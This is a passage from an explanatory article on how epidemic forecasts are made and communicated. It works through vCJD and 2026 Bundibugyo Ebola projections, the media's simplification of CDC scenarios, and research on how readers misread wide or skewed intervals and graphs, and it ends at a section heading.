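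A forecaster can also defend a high upper bound by arguing that it prompted people to prevent the outcome. This argument is weak for the range forecast in 2000, because most of the infections from beef had already happened, the main food controls dated from 1989 and 1996, and there was no cure, so hardly anything could have lowered the number of deaths from beef. The argument is stronger for transfusions, where public health measures had cut the worst case from 900 future deaths to 300, according to a modelling study described in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD*.

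For Ebola the argument is stronger, because a faster response could prevent most of the projected cases. CDC described its estimates as "a warning and a call to action", according to Medical News Today. Funk and colleagues call the 1.4 million a gross overestimate but note that others later credited it with helping to trigger the international response. It is hard to tell how much the projection contributed, because the US government and international organizations had already announced commitments before it came out.

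The 2010 forecast is therefore easier to criticize as needlessly alarming than the 2000 range. In 2000, the data were consistent with a very large epidemic. By 2010, deaths had been falling for most of a decade, and the high figures came largely from cautious assumptions about transfusions that could not be checked against the data.

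## What did the 2026 Ebola projections show, and what happened?

On 15 May 2026, the health ministries of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment. The virus had probably been spreading since February. Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 confirmed cases, but the Congolese one is now the second largest Ebola outbreak on record, after the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. By 2 December it had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

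The table gives the Congolese counts on the dates that matter for the forecasts below. Most come from WHO's bulletins, but the July count is from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026), the August count is from ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), and the October count is from *ebola bundibugyo 2026* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026).

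| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases a day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 41 |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | 88 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 78 |
| 19 October | 9,637 | 4,646 | 69 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

The outbreak grew quickly until August. Since then it has added roughly 60 to 80 confirmed cases a day, and WHO still describes transmission as high and sustained.

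### How large was the outbreak at the start?

A forecast has to start from the number of people already infected, and in May nobody knew it. On 18 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 33 confirmed cases and 516 suspected ones. Epistorm's median estimate of 773 infections, from that day, assumes that health workers had detected every infected traveller who left the country. The group repeated the calculation for lower detection rates:

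| Share of infected travellers detected | Median | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 773 | 237 to 1,811 |
| 66% | 1,061 | 396 to 2,231 |
| 50% | 1,350 | 571 to 2,635 |

Epistorm presented its projections well in most respects. The summary gives the median, the interval and the detection assumption in one sentence. A graph shows the whole distribution, with a dashed line at the median and a shaded band for the interval, and readers can switch between the three detection rates. The text explains that the intervals are wide because only two cases had been exported. But the summary uses only the 100% detection rate, which gives the smallest outbreak. At 50% detection the median is 75% higher, and someone who considered all three rates plausible would have needed a range from 237 to about 2,600.

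In its review, ECDC gives the Epiforecasts estimate of infections by 13 June as a 90% credible interval of 2,321 to 8,011, without a median. A reader who wanted one number might well take the midpoint, about 5,200. If the distribution is symmetric on a log scale, the median is about 4,300, which is 35% of the way up the interval.

Besides this interval, Epiforecasts released samples from the posterior distribution, so anyone could calculate the median or the probability of exceeding a chosen number. The team reran the model whenever new data arrived, kept the earlier versions online and showed how the estimate had changed between them. A figure quoted from a live estimate soon goes out of date, so it needs a date next to it, as in ECDC's review.

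ECDC also expresses both estimates as multiples of the reported cases. Epistorm's estimate is 1.16 times the reported number, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.7, and Epiforecasts' is 3.0 to 10.2 times. These multiples can't be compared to judge whether health workers were missing a larger share of cases in June than in May, because they use different case counts. Epiforecasts' multiple is based on laboratory-confirmed cases. Epistorm's must be based on a total that includes suspected cases, because there were only 35 confirmed cases in the two countries at the time. A multiple of 0.4 is possible only if most of the suspected cases did not have Ebola.

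### How CDC made its projection

On 5 June CDC published the scenario projections by Mooring and colleagues. They produced them in four steps:

1. They simulated outbreaks with a branching process. A run stopped when nobody in a generation infected anyone else, or when it reached 5,000 deaths.
2. They kept 500 runs that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May. Because many deaths had no laboratory confirmation, they did this three times, for 50, 100 and 200 deaths.
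3. From 24 May on, they isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of the people with symptoms in each run. Isolation began after two days on average, and isolated patients infected nobody else.
4. They counted the cases and deaths in each run up to 22 August, 90 days later.

Three death counts and four isolation levels make twelve scenarios. With 50 deaths by 24 May, the results were:

| Share of patients isolated | 20,000 or more cases | 4,000 or more deaths |
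|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

With 95% isolation, every run stayed below 10,000 cases.

The projections also depended heavily on the assumed number of deaths. With 70% of patients in isolation, 6% of runs reached 10,000 cases assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, compared with 42% assuming 200. Mooring and colleagues point out that assuming more deaths has about the same effect as assuming that the response started later.

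Even within one scenario, the largest outbreaks depended on R0. In the scenario with 50 deaths and 70% isolation, 20% of the runs with an above-median R0 reached 2,000 deaths, compared with none of the runs with a below-median R0.

CDC published the probability of passing certain thresholds instead of a median and a 95% interval. One reason may be that runs stopped if they reached 5,000 deaths. Those runs have no final size, so the team could not have calculated the mean or the upper quantiles, but they could still count how many runs had become very large.

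The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the distribution. In the scenario with 50 deaths and 20% isolation, 15% of runs ended below 10,000 cases and 35% ended below 20,000. A lognormal distribution with these two quantiles has a median of about 30,000 and a 95% interval from about 3,700 to 240,000, so the median lies 11% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound. The upper bound depends entirely on the assumed lognormal shape and should not be read as a serious prediction. The scenario was probably about as skewed as the invented forecast of 100 to 10,000 cases, but readers could not have seen this from the published percentages alone.

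### Was the projection too high?

By 22 August the two countries had 5,534 confirmed cases, just over a quarter of 20,000. Taken at face value, this count fits the scenario with 70% isolation, in which 94% of runs stayed below 10,000 cases, compared with only 15% of runs with 20% isolation.

However, the model counts everyone who is infected, and Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said in August that health workers were finding only 30% to 40% of cases. According to Health Policy Watch, one reason he gave was that Bundibugyo virus causes milder symptoms than the better-known Zaire species of Ebola, without the bleeding, so it is easily mistaken for other illnesses. At that detection rate, 5,534 confirmed cases mean about 13,800 to 18,400 actual cases. That is within the range of 10,000 to 20,000, which contains 20% of the runs that assumed 20% isolation but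 only 5% of those that assumed 70%. Correcting for missed cases therefore reverses the conclusion about which scenario fits better.

Boum was relaying the estimates of various experts, and the correction is rough. Deaths provide a check that does not depend on it. There were 2,644 deaths by 22 August, and including any that health workers missed would raise the total. With 70% isolation, only 10% of runs reached 2,000 deaths if 50 people had died by 24 May, and 27% did if 100 had. The death count is therefore also evidence against the high-isolation scenario, although this evidence is weaker if the disease kills more than a third of patients, the share CDC assumed.

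Nobody measured how many patients were in isolation. At CDC's press briefing on 5 June, Satish Pillai, who led the agency's Ebola response, could not give a percentage but believed it was at the lower end of the scenarios (transcript, CDC, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). *Notes from the Field* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) still lists the share of patients isolated within 24 hours as "not available" for 21 August.

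Indirect evidence suggests that Pillai was right. If health workers were finding 30% to 40% of cases, the isolation level cannot have been much above 40%, because they can hardly isolate patients they have not found. Kabasele and colleagues also report that 59% of confirmed deaths in the three weeks to 21 August occurred outside Ebola treatment units. The scenarios with more isolation were already partly out of date when they appeared, because they assumed that isolation had begun at full strength twelve days earlier.

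If isolation was near 20%, the outcome was lower than most of CDC's runs but not surprising, since 35% of the runs also ended below 20,000 cases. At Boum's detection rate, 20,000 actual cases would mean 6,000 to 8,000 in the official figures. The confirmed count rose through that range between late August and late September, one to five weeks after the projection's end date.

### ECDC's criticism of R0

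ECDC reviewed the available models on 17 June and concluded that CDC had potentially overestimated the number of cases. The median R0 in CDC's model was 2.51, compared with an estimate of 1.37 for an earlier outbreak of the same virus. Over six generations, an R of 2.5 multiplies infections by 244 and an R of 1.37 by less than 7, so the choice of R0 could easily affect the projected number of cases more than the isolation level does.

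Matching the runs to the death count could not determine R0, because an outbreak with a low R0 that starts early can cause the same 50 deaths by 24 May as one with a high R0 that starts later. Mooring and colleagues acknowledge that the true R0 might be higher or lower than they assumed, and that a more precise estimate would require good data on cases and deaths over time.

Later growth gives a rough estimate of R0. Confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo increased 10.7-fold between 6 June and 22 August, doubling about every 22 days. With 15 days per generation, this corresponds to an R of about 1.6. Some patients had already entered isolation and people had become more careful, so R0 must have been higher. It was about 2.0 if these changes reduced transmission by 20%, and 2.5, as CDC assumed, if they reduced it by 36%. Better testing could also have made the outbreak appear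 to grow faster than it did, in which case all of these values are too high.

ECDC's criticism is therefore plausible, but the number of cases on 22 August does not prove it, because either a high R0 with moderate control or a lower R0 with very little control could have produced that number. ECDC similarly attributes the variation between the models it reviewed mainly to uncertainty about the outbreak, not to differences in quality. It also notes that CDC left out changes in behavior, and that the method is best suited to the early stages of an outbreak. The steady daily case numbers since August support the last point, because a model with constant exponential growth would have projected far too many cases by November.

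### Forecasts that were too low

Other forecasts for the same outbreak turned out much too low. Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted curves to the confirmed cases up to 14 July and extended them for six months. Two of the three scenarios use S-shaped curves, one logistic and one Gompertz. The Gompertz curve slows down earlier and takes longer to level off. The third scenario adds 47.6 cases a day, the average of the previous two weeks.

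The last column of the table below gives the confirmed cases. The August figure is from TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026), and the October figure is interpolated between the counts in the first table.

| Date | Logistic | Gompertz | Constant increase | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 2,388 | 2,898 | 3,550 | 4,665 |
| 14 October 2026 | 2,434 | 3,428 | 6,456 | about 9,300 |
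| 14 January 2027 | 2,435 | 3,508 | 10,839 | 12,550 by 2 December |

After one month, the count was above all three scenarios. By 17 November, with eight weeks left in the projection period, it had passed the highest figure projected for January.

The S-shaped curves gave narrow, nearly symmetric 95% ranges for January, 2,182 to 2,722 for the logistic curve and 3,049 to 4,110 for the Gompertz curve. The Gompertz estimate is 43% of the way up its range, and the upper end is only 1.17 times the estimate. A reader could easily take these for precise forecasts.

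Mwenebitu and colleagues calculated these ranges with a residual bootstrap. They measured how far each data point lay from the fitted curve, randomly reassigned those errors to the points, fitted the curve again, and repeated this 2,000 times. The resulting range reflects scatter around the curve but not uncertainty about whether the outbreak follows a curve of this shape. Their own results suggest that this omitted uncertainty is large. The more flexible Richards curve gave almost the same result as the Gompertz curve when the team restricted its shape to values they considered biologically plausible. Without the restriction, it fitted the data more closely, with a typical error of 19 cases instead of 34, and levelled off at more than 24,000 cases. The same data were therefore compatible with final sizes that differed sevenfold.

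The paper says that the data could not determine the final size, and it calls the three scenarios "conditional planning scenarios". In the paper's own test, the Gompertz method was fitted to earlier data four times and underestimated the total for 14 July each time, by 6% to 27%. There was also reason to doubt the logistic scenario, because it allowed for only 362 more cases in six months when the outbreak was adding that many about every eight days.

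Changes in testing may partly explain the slowdown in the data. In mid-May there were a few dozen confirmed cases but probably hundreds of infections, so confirmed cases at first rose faster than the outbreak as laboratories caught up. After that, growth in the confirmed count would have slowed even if the virus was spreading just as fast. An S-shaped curve fitted to such data will level off too early. Mwenebitu and colleagues list changes in case detection among several possible explanations, but their data cannot show which was the most important.

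Forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus were also too low in early June. *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) also lists central forecasts of 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. The two countries had 534 confirmed cases on 6 June, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), so forecasters expected about a 2.7-fold increase in twelve weeks, but the count increased at least 11-fold. The Congolese total passed the forecast for the whole outbreak by the middle of August and reached 5,794 on 26 August and 6,757 on 7 September, according to the WHO report and the bulletin that followed it.

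Metaculus lists these central forecasts without intervals, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasters were overconfident. An interval symmetric on a log scale around 1,442 would have needed an F of at least 4 to contain the outcome. An interval with an F of 4 is much wider than the ranges around the S-shaped curves but narrower than the interval in the invented forecast, which has an F of 10. For deaths by 31 May, predicted at most two weeks ahead, the central forecast was 187 and the outcome was 301.

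These misses are weak evidence that Metaculus forecasts are usually too low, because only nine people had answered the question about cases and all the errors come from one outbreak that grew faster than they expected. The misses do count against the idea that outbreak forecasts always exaggerate, since the central case forecast for 1 September was at most a quarter of the outcome. By contrast, CDC's low-isolation scenario had a reconstructed median of 30,000, about twice the estimated number of actual cases on 22 August.

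### From "65% if" to "could exceed 20,000"

At the briefing on 5 June, Jason Asher, the director of CDC's forecasting center, said, "A scenario is not a forecast," and warned reporters that modelling results are easy to misread. But he made a small error in his own summary, saying that with 20% isolation, more than 20,000 cases were projected "in 2 out of 3 of our scenarios". He meant two-thirds of the simulations within a single scenario, and he used the right word later when answering a question.

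The full result has two conditions and a probability. If there had been 50 deaths by 24 May, and if 20% of patients had entered isolation from that day on, there was a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August. News reports that day shortened this in different ways:

- ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) added "without urgent public health measures" in its headline. This keeps the condition in a vague form and replaces the probability with "could". CDC's scenario did include some measures, since one in five patients was in isolation.
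- NPR's *CDC report* (2026) began by saying that the outbreak could result in "upwards of 20,000 cases" within three months. The opening sentence contains neither the isolation level nor the probability.
- Stobbe (2026), in *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases*, an Associated Press story, made clear that the outcome depended on how quickly patients entered isolation. But he described the scenarios as "spanning from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000".

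The last description presents a category boundary as the best case. CDC sorted its runs into three groups: fewer than 10,000 cases, 10,000 to 19,999, and 20,000 or more. With 70% isolation, 94% of runs had fewer than 10,000 cases, but someone who read only the news story would think that even a good response would leave 10,000 people infected.

None of the headlines was false. "Could exceed 20,000" is true whether the probability is 65% or the 1% that CDC calculated for 70% isolation, so the number of cases in August could not prove it wrong. ECDC included more of the result in one sentence of its key findings, which gives the 65% probability, the three-month horizon and the 20% isolation level, but not the assumed 50 deaths.

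At the briefing, journalists from ABC News and the Associated Press asked how many patients were actually in isolation. Without an answer, they could not tell whether 65%, 17% or 1% was the most relevant probability.

Stobbe also asked how many of the scenarios were worse than the West African epidemic, the comparison central to CDC's message. Asher replied that the team had not calculated this. The comparison is also between modelled infections and reported cases. At the detection rate Boum gave in August, a modelled outbreak would need at least 70,000 infections to match the more than 28,000 cases reported in West Africa.

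## How do people read an interval that spans orders of magnitude?

A reader who sees the interval from 100 to 10,000 and assumes the midpoint is most likely will expect 5,050 cases. If the invented forecast is exactly lognormal, the outbreak has only about an 8% chance of being larger than that. A forecast of 5,050 would be off by about 3,880 cases on average, compared with 1,520 for the median.

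The same reader will probably also misjudge the threshold probabilities. The table compares the invented forecast with what two people might conclude from the bounds alone. One spreads the 95% probability evenly between the bounds, and the other imagines a bell curve centered on the midpoint.

| Probability of at least | Invented forecast | Evenly spread | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 50% | 89% | 95% |
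| 2,000 cases | 28% | 79% | 89% |
| 5,000 cases | 9% | 50% | 51% |

Suppose the person who imagines a bell curve orders the treatment beds in the earlier example, where a missing bed costs nine times as much as an unused one. The 90% quantile of that bell curve is about 8,300 cases, so they would order 830 beds instead of 450. On average, 653 beds would stay empty instead of 297, and the total cost would be 21% higher. The increase is fairly small only because shortages are so expensive in this example. If a missing bed and an unused one cost the same, ordering for the midpoint would cost 2.6 times as much as ordering for the median.

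### What people imagine between the bounds

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people think probability is distributed across a numerical range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw ranges for various quantities, with no information about the distribution, and chose one of three descriptions: all values are equally likely, central values are more likely, or extreme values are more likely. Most split fairly evenly between the first two, and a small percentage chose the third.

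Both popular answers center the distribution on the interval's midpoint. The options did not include a skewed distribution, so the task could not show whether anyone had imagined one.

Adding a best estimate made more people think of a roughly normal distribution, and simple graphs reduced the differences between people's interpretations. That helps if the forecast is symmetric. If it is skewed, readers can at least see from a best estimate of 1,000 that the center is not at 5,050, but those who assume a bell curve will still get the upper tail wrong. Showing them a standard bell curve would make the misunderstanding worse.

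Numeracy may not protect readers either. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, more numerate people were more likely to imagine a bell curve. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that all values were about equally likely. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* found that people assumed something close to a normal distribution. That is usually a sensible assumption for tomorrow's temperature, but readers may also apply it to case counts.

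In the two studies of *Seeing What You Want to See*, people's motives and worldviews also affected how they imagined the distribution within an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. An interval from 100 to 10,000 cases leaves a lot of room for this, because someone who thinks officials exaggerate can expect 200 cases and someone who is already frightened can expect 9,000.

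The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarizes the closest match to the invented forecast, an older experiment by Johnson and Slovic. They told a convenience sample of Americans that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in 1 person in a million, with a range of zero to 10 in a million. The best estimate was therefore 10% of the way up the range, almost the same position as in the invented forecast. Still, about half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. Someone who read the invented forecast this way would expect 10,000 cases.

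*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites a second study that supports this result and another with mixed findings. It also cites research in which people tended to blame such uncertainty on the experts' self-interest or incompetence. Someone who suspects a company or an agency of playing down a danger has a reason to believe the top figure. That reason may be weaker for an outbreak forecast, so half of all readers would not necessarily expect 10,000 cases. But the experiment shows that naming a central estimate does not always keep readers from believing the top figure.

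Describing the tail in words causes a different error. The same review reports an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people saw how often laptop batteries had lasted different lengths of time, from 2.5 to 4.5 hours. When asked for an "improbable" battery life, they preferred 5 or 6 hours, which had never occurred, to times that had occurred in 10% of cases. A reader told that 5,000 or more cases are "unlikely" may therefore think this is practically impossible, although its probability is 9%. Adding numbers to such words makes people's interpretations more consistent, but it may not remove this effect.

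### Does giving a range reduce trust?

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. For example, one text put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only the estimate, others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

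| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. When the team combined four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement, and the range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article on unemployment, and adding a range changed neither kind of trust.

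These ranges were much narrower than the invented one; the upper bound for unemployment was 5% above the estimate. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and people thought the number was about equally uncertain each time. The team suggests that participants could not tell whether a range was wide without more context.

Their widest range was for a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with bounds of 17,000 and 215,000. The upper bound is nearly 13 times the lower one, but the estimate is exactly in the middle. Giving the range together with the estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, while giving the range alone reduced it by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This difference is a good reason to keep the median next to the interval, though the experiment did not test how people react to an upper bound 100 times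 the lower one.

The texts were also about present or past facts, and the team acknowledges that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) partly address this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, which reports an international survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics. The first study had 10,519 participants. At most, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number, and it did not affect trust in the source. A second study found similarly small effects for current and future COVID-19 figures. Vague statements that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both the number and the source, although this varied by country and context.

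None of these results shows that people understood the ranges, because someone can trust a forecast and still think the midpoint of its range is the most likely outcome.

### Logarithmic and linear graphs

The invented forecast is symmetric on a log scale, so readers can see its skew on a graph with a linear scale but not on one with a log scale.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw it on a linear scale and half on a log scale. The first question was whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. According to the team's blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% of the linear group answered correctly, but only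 41% of the log group did, which is below the 50% expected from picking one of the two periods at random.

A similar question about an invented infection gave a more extreme result. The published regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group answered correctly. Most people in the log group probably looked at the slope, which flattens on a log scale when the growth rate falls, even if the number of new deaths is still rising.

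The participants also predicted total deaths one week later. The average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the log group, while the actual number was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the log group made predictions inside the 95% interval of a standard statistical forecast, which ran from about 49,200 to 62,600. Both groups were similarly confident in their answers.

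The questions may have favored the linear scale, which makes it easy to compare two increases. A reader of the blog post pointed out that the log graph had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, and that a log scale might be better for other questions, such as whether transmission had slowed. The team replied that they could not rule this out. They had taken both graphs from a popular website, so the missing marks at least reflected what the public was seeing.

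The evidence that the scale changed people's policy preferences is much weaker. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group supported business closures less strongly but wanted them to last longer. However, when compared directly, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy questions. The reported differences appear only after the team adjusts for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph. The scale itself affected that understanding, so adjusting for it can create differences that the random assignment did not produce. The finding that the linear group worried more about the health crisis is similarly weak, since it reaches the 5% significance level only with the full set of adjustments.

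Other studies of these effects have conflicting results as well. Romano and colleagues cite a study that Ryan and Evers ran a week after theirs, which also found that the scale affected policy preferences. They also cite a Canadian study by Sevi and colleagues in which the scale had no impact.

None of the graphs in the Romano experiment had a forecast interval, so we can only infer that people who misread a curve on a log scale will probably misread a shaded band on that scale too. They might see a median in the middle of the band and conclude that the outcome is as likely to be a few thousand cases below the median as a few thousand above it.

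### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have long known that people tend to underestimate exponential growth because they extend the curve in too straight a line. This error affects the upper bound of a skewed forecast far more than the median.

In the invented outbreak there are 100 cases today. At the central growth rate, cases reach 215 after 30 days. A reader who expects the same number of cases to be added in each of the next two months will predict about 450 on day 90, while the forecast median is 1,000. At the upper growth rate, cases reach 464 after 30 days, and the same reasoning gives about 1,200 on day 90 instead of 10,000. To this reader, the median looks about twice as high as it should be and the upper bound more than eight times too high, so they may well conclude that the forecaster is scaremongering.

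This error may lead people who see only the current count and the growth rate to expect too few cases, whereas the midpoint misreading may lead people who see the interval to expect far too many. The predictions in the Romano experiment were too high on average, but they were for only one week ahead, and the curve was already flattening on the log scale, so they are weak evidence of how people judge exponential growth over several months.

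### Bands, lines and sample trajectories

Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, tested the kinds of graphs the CDC had on its website in 2020. In two online experiments, 2,549 residents of California and New York rated COVID-19 risks on a seven-point scale, looked at one graph of deaths for at least 90 seconds, and rated the risks again.

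In the first experiment, a 95% band raised the average rating of how dangerous the disease seemed by 0.09 points, while a 50% band made from the same 35 models lowered it by 0.03. Both graphs showed the same forecast, so the difference came from the interval level alone. Drawing all 35 models as separate lines raised the rating by 0.14, but a graph with no forecast raised it by almost as much.

The difference was clearer in the second experiment, where six separate model lines raised ratings by 0.41 points, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 for bands, gradients and a graph without a forecast. The team had picked the six models for their minimal assumptions rather than to match the range of the bands, so part of the difference may come from what the models predicted.

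In the first experiment, when weekly deaths in California were falling but the cumulative total was still rising, graphs of cumulative deaths raised perceived risk and graphs of weekly deaths did not. In the second experiment, when weekly deaths were also rising, the cumulative graphs no longer raised perceived risk more than the weekly graphs did. People seem to have reacted mainly to the slope of the line. Padilla and colleagues note that their risk questions had no correct answers and that they did not measure behavior, so a larger increase in perceived risk is not necessarily an improvement.

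Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested whether people saw the right distribution. In their first experiment, 480 people looked at climate forecasts drawn either as bands around a median or as 9 or 22 separate lines. With bands, people were more likely to assume a normal distribution, and the range of plausible outcomes seemed narrower to them. The lines made the actual shape easier to identify, especially when there were 22.

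This is encouraging for skewed forecasts, because a few lines far above the rest would make a long upper tail visible. But Zou and colleagues simulated only uniform, normal and two-peaked distributions, not a strongly right-skewed one like the invented forecast. In a second experiment with 900 people, they made some lines thinner or fainter to give them less weight. People could still recognize the distribution, but faint lines made the range seem narrower, so a forecaster who draws the rare large outbreaks faintly may hide the tail again.

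Separate lines can also help people predict. *Striking a Balance* (2024) used real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from the US Forecast Hub, described to participants only as deaths from "a type of disease". Its two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants, compared displays ranging from every model's line to a single summary band. Participants predicted best and were least surprised by the actual outcome when they saw eight lines. The researchers sorted the forecasts into eight groups by their final values and showed one line from each, so an outlier could keep its own line.

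This method gives an outlier as much space as a large group of models that agree. This helps readers when the outcome is unusual, but it could make them overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes when the majority is right. The researchers classed the relationship between the forecasts and the outcome as "contrasting" in three of the study's five sets of forecasts, which may have favored a display that preserves outliers.

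*Striking a Balance* reports that more summarized displays may be better for trust, and *Vistrust* (2023) found that complex science graphs, including some about COVID-19, can reduce trust. A forecaster may therefore have to choose between a graph that people understand better and one they trust more.

The experiments above mostly tested members of the public, so they provide little direct evidence about officials. But expertise doesn't reliably prevent misreading. Romano and colleagues cite research in which experts had trouble with log graphs, and Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine misinterpreted confidence intervals. Officials can at least ask the forecaster what an interval means. One of three forecasting experts interviewed by Zou and colleagues said that people who see a value with some uncertainty often don't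 know whether the uncertainty covers all of the results or is a statistical summary.

### Why a band can hide the peak

A reader who interprets a shaded band correctly may still be misled about the course of an epidemic, because the edge of the band is usually not the path of any single simulated epidemic. Forecasters usually calculate the quantiles separately for each date and join them up.

Suppose ten simulated epidemics each cover ten weeks, with 1,000 new cases in one peak week and 100 in every other week, and each run peaks in a different week. In any given week, nine runs have 100 cases and one has 1,000. A band containing the middle half of the values is a flat line at 100, although every epidemic reaches 1,000. A 95% band runs from 100 to 1,000 in all ten weeks, which wrongly suggests that cases could stay at 1,000 throughout.

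*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary island of a million people, where epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Based on the epidemiologists' summary bands, the islanders prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infected people, but the peak is above 4,000 in every simulation.

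The same thing happened in real COVID-19 projections for Denmark. The team simulated daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020 under three assumptions about social distancing. In the worst-case scenario, 67% of the peaks were above the 75% quantile for their day, compared with 25% of all simulated values. The share was 54% in the moderate scenario and 38% in the best case. An uncertain growth rate makes this problem likely, because faster epidemics tend to peak earlier and the curves then cross.

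Juul and colleagues propose ranking whole curves instead of single values. In one version, they repeatedly draw a random set of curves and check which of the others stay entirely within the area the set covers. The curves that do so most often count as the most central, and the band covers the most central half. A planner who cares about the peak can instead rank the curves by their highest value. Different rankings give different bands, and the team says researchers still need to compare the rankings' advantages.

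Their other proposal is that the forecaster replace bands with a count of the simulations that contain an event that matters, such as at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row. In the Danish worst-case projections, the probability of at least 400 new patients a day for 40 days in a row was below 1%.

The invented forecast does not have this problem, because it predicts a cumulative total on a single date and the quantiles for that date are correct. The problem would arise if the ministry used a graph of weekly cases to estimate how many beds it will need at the peak.

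## How should such a forecast be reported?

Forecasters can report one predictive distribution in several formats. The table gives the invented forecast in six of them.

| Format | The invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Median and 95% interval | 1,000 cases (95% interval 100 to 10,000) |
| Interval without a center | 100 to 10,000 cases |
| Several quantiles | 100 (2.5%), 450 (25%), 1,000 (50%), 2,200 (75%), 10,000 (97.5%) |
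| Threshold probabilities | 28% chance of at least 2,000 cases, 9% of at least 5,000, 2.5% of at least 10,000 |
| Separate scenarios | 100 cases if growth stops now, 1,000 if cases double every 27 days, 10,000 if they double every 13.5 days |
| Verbal category | Large outbreak (more than 500 cases), low confidence |

The scenarios happen to contain the same three numbers as the first row, but without any probabilities.

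### Intervals with and without a center

The median with a 95% interval is the shortest format that gives both a central figure and the extent of the uncertainty, so it suits most summaries. It doesn't show how likely 5,000 cases are, or whether the distribution has two peaks. *The decision uncertainty toolkit* reports that many teams summarized their COVID-19 results with a mean or median to make them easier to understand, but a median alone doesn't show that 10,000 cases are possible.

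A narrow range can be reported without a central estimate. SPI-M-O, a group of modellers advising the UK government, published its estimates of R as ranges, with a note on its July 2020 statement that the most likely values are "somewhere towards the middle" (SPI-M-O (2020)). That is good advice for a range such as 1.0 to 1.2, even if the distribution is slightly skewed, but for a range of 100 to 10,000 cases it would point readers to about 5,000. Later wording in the UK government's *The R number in the UK* is safer because it says only that the true values probably lie within the range.

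A good reason to leave out the center is that readers may fix on it and ignore the rest of the interval. *Forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment in which intervals without means led to the least biased decisions when the variance was fairly high, although marking the mean made little difference overall. But readers who see no center tend to assume it is the midpoint of the interval.

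*Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* has a better solution, which is to report the 95% range before the median and wider ranges before narrower ones. This order works well for a skewed forecast, as long as the range and median are in the same sentence. A range without a central estimate is appropriate only if the forecaster has no probabilities, for example because the ends of the range come from combining extreme assumptions. The range then needs a label such as "range across scenarios".

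### Why one interval is not enough

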